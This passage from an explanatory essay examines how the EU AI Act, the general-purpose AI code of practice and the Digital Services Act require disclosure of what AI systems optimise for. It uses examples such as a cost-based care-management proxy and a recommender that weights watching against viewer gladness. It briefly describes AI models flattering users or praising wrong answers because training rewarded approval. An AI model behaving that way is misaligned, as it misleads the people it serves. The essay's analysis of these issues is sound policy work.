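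The first two entries put the stated goal next to the training objective, so a reader who knows that sick people can receive too little care would have a reason to ask questions. The other three would probably reassure the same reader. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups, but a model can be very accurate for every group while predicting the wrong target variable. The provider must also describe foreseeable risks of discrimination, but a company that regards cost as a fair measure of need might not foresee that using it could discriminate.

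The wording also allows vague answers. "Designed to optimise for" could refer to a function in the code, a business metric or a general aim such as helping doctors. A provider that wrote "accurate and timely identification of patients" would repeat the goal without disclosing the metric. The requirement will reveal mismatches between the two only if regulators insist on an answer specific enough that an engineer could find it in the code.

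Annex XI of the Act contains a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Developers can meet it by filling in a form that accompanies a voluntary code of practice. In the copy of the form published by Dastra, a compliance-software company, developers must give a general description of the training process, including what the model is "designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of different parameters".

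For a chat model, a developer might list several reward signals, as OpenAI did after withdrawing its update to GPT-4o. A regulator could not tell from the list alone whether the model was likely to flatter people, because that depends on the signals' weights, as in the invented example of the poor business plan. It is unclear whether "the relevance of different parameters" covers those weights. Even if the file included them, it could not show that the objective fits every purpose for which customers use a general-purpose model.

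### Who can read the files, and from when

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) lets the EU's AI Office request information about general-purpose models from the companies that sign it, including on behalf of national authorities. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the same code under its Italian title, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and to cover only what is strictly necessary. It also requires the recipients to keep the information confidential.

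| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
| Regulators | Authorities and testing bodies that check compliance | AI Office on request, national authorities through it |
| Business customers | Instructions for use | The parts of the file meant for them, and more if they need it |
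| Public | No duty to publish the file | Developers need only consider publishing it |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. Listed uses would otherwise have had to comply from 2 August 2026, and regulated products a year later. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The duty to write the Annex IV file is in Section 2, so in late 2026 a company selling hiring software in the EU has no duty under the Act to record what its system optimises.

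Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can request extra information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits, and developers who sign the code must normally answer within 14 days. A school-software company whose AI maths tutor praises wrong answers could reasonably argue that it needs to know whether training rewarded the model for winning users' approval. The developer could still refuse to reveal trade secrets. Pupils and parents have no similar right to request information.

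Signatories must also update the file when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. If a developer added users' ratings as a reward signal, the AI Office could compare the entries from before and after the change. But the developer sends the information only on request, so the Office would have to know when to ask.

The documentation duty does not apply to models released under free and open-source licences that meet certain conditions, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Anyone can download such a model and learn much about its behaviour by testing it, but the tests give only indirect evidence of what its developer rewarded.

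### What a public statement can leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives ordinary users more information. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in terms and conditions that anyone can read. The statement must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

But a recommender's parameters are different from its objective. Suppose the invented video site says it considers what a person has watched, what similar people have watched and how new each video is. The recommender could use these three inputs to predict either whether the person will watch a video or whether they will be glad they did. If the site adds that viewing history matters most "because it helps us find videos you love", it is explaining the parameter's importance by repeating its stated goal.

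A more candid site might name the predictions it combines. Suppose its formula adds the chance that a person watches a video to 1.2 times the chance that they are glad they watched. The site could truthfully say that gladness carries more weight than watching. Using the original figures for videos A and B:

- A: 0.60 + 1.2 × 0.20 = 0.84
- B: 0.40 + 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.82

The site would still recommend A, which leaves fewer viewers glad. If the weight on gladness were 1.5, B would score 0.925 to A's 0.90, and the public statement would be equally true. Readers could tell the two recommenders apart only if the site published its weights or the share of viewers who were glad. Weights can be hard to interpret in a real formula with hundreds of terms, so most people would learn more from the share of glad viewers.

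### Whether disclosure invites gaming

A company that publishes its metric also tells people how to score well on it. If the video site announced that it ranks videos by how likely people are to watch them, more makers would add cliffhangers. One of Schor's interviewees thought that explaining in advance what a system looks for might lead insurance customers to lie, whereas a video maker could respond by making a different video. That video may be worse. But if the site accurately measured how glad viewers were, makers could raise their scores only by pleasing viewers. So the danger of publishing a metric depends largely on how bad the metric is.

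*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on a much older dispute in computer security. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence. An attacker may find a flaw that nobody has published. Secrecy also gives designers false confidence and keeps out people who would have reported the flaw.

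This reply works well for metrics that people can discover by experiment. A video maker can upload the same clip under two titles and compare the views, but a viewer has no comparable way to test whether the site values gladness. Keeping the metric secret may therefore hide it from critics for longer than from the people who game it.

The comparison with ciphers is weaker in two respects. A proxy has nothing like a cipher's key, which stays secret after the design becomes public. Anyone who knows that the site counts views can try to raise views without pleasing anybody. Software developers can often repair a flaw once they know about it, but a company that finds a flaw in its proxy may have no better measure of its goal. Hall and colleagues do not claim that the security field's experience transfers completely, and they note that much of it survives as folklore and institutional memory,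 with few written records.

They also do not recommend publishing every detail, which bears on the worry of the fraud specialist in the Mozilla survey that disclosure would help fraudsters. A bank could disclose that its system minimises the money lost to fraud without revealing which transactions trigger an alarm. Customers could then ask whether the bank also counts the harm of blocking an honest person's card. Fraudsters would learn that the system gives less weight to small thefts, which they could probably guess, but they would learn much more from the exact threshold for an alarm.

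Delaying publication can also limit the damage. Security researchers often tell a developer about a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before publishing it. Obermeyer and colleagues took a similar approach when they brought their results to the developer of the care-management tool. This works for a flaw that somebody has already found, but it doesn't help outsiders find one in a metric they have never seen.

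Hall and colleagues also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. A published metric likewise does little good unless somebody compares it with the goal and the company is willing to change it. For most consumer products, publishing the objective seems better than keeping it secret, because the people with most to gain from gaming it can often work it out. Companies are justified in withholding more detail about fraud and malware detection, though not the general aim.

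### Mismatches the author has not noticed

Writing documentation might help builders notice a bad metric. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence from their use. They identify ethical reflection as one of four ways documentation could improve decisions, since a builder who has to describe possible harms may decide to do more about them. But only eight of the 37 proposals included evidence about putting them into practice. The evidence also showed common obstacles, including too little time or reward for the work and limits on what staff can do about an ethical concern.

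A builder who writes "find patients with complex health needs" on one line and "predict cost" on the next may notice the difference. This is most likely if the builder chose the proxy in a hurry or inherited it from another team, and much less likely if the builder had a considered reason for the choice. The care-management developer had such a reason, so its documentation could have been complete and honest and still have repeated the product's mistake.

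Someone else could find that mistake if the file recorded the choice in enough detail. Winecoff and Bogen recommend writing documentation during development because the process may be very hard to reconstruct later. At CarCorp, such a record would have shown the earlier target and the reason for dropping it, which staff left out when they explained the project's failure.

The reader of the technical documentation also needs knowledge its author lacked. A doctor might immediately question the use of cost as a measure of need, while an engineer at a regulator might check only the error rate. Annex IV does not require a provider to consult either, and the public can't supply the missing expertise because the documentation is confidential.

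Regulators could make the file more revealing by requiring providers to report how a system performs on at least one measure of its stated goal besides the training target, broken down by the groups it affects. A provider would need this evidence before claiming that its metric was appropriate. The care-management developer would have had to compare its scores with patients' illnesses as well as their bills, and would probably have found the disparity itself. A provider could still choose a flattering second measure, and some goals have no good alternative measure.
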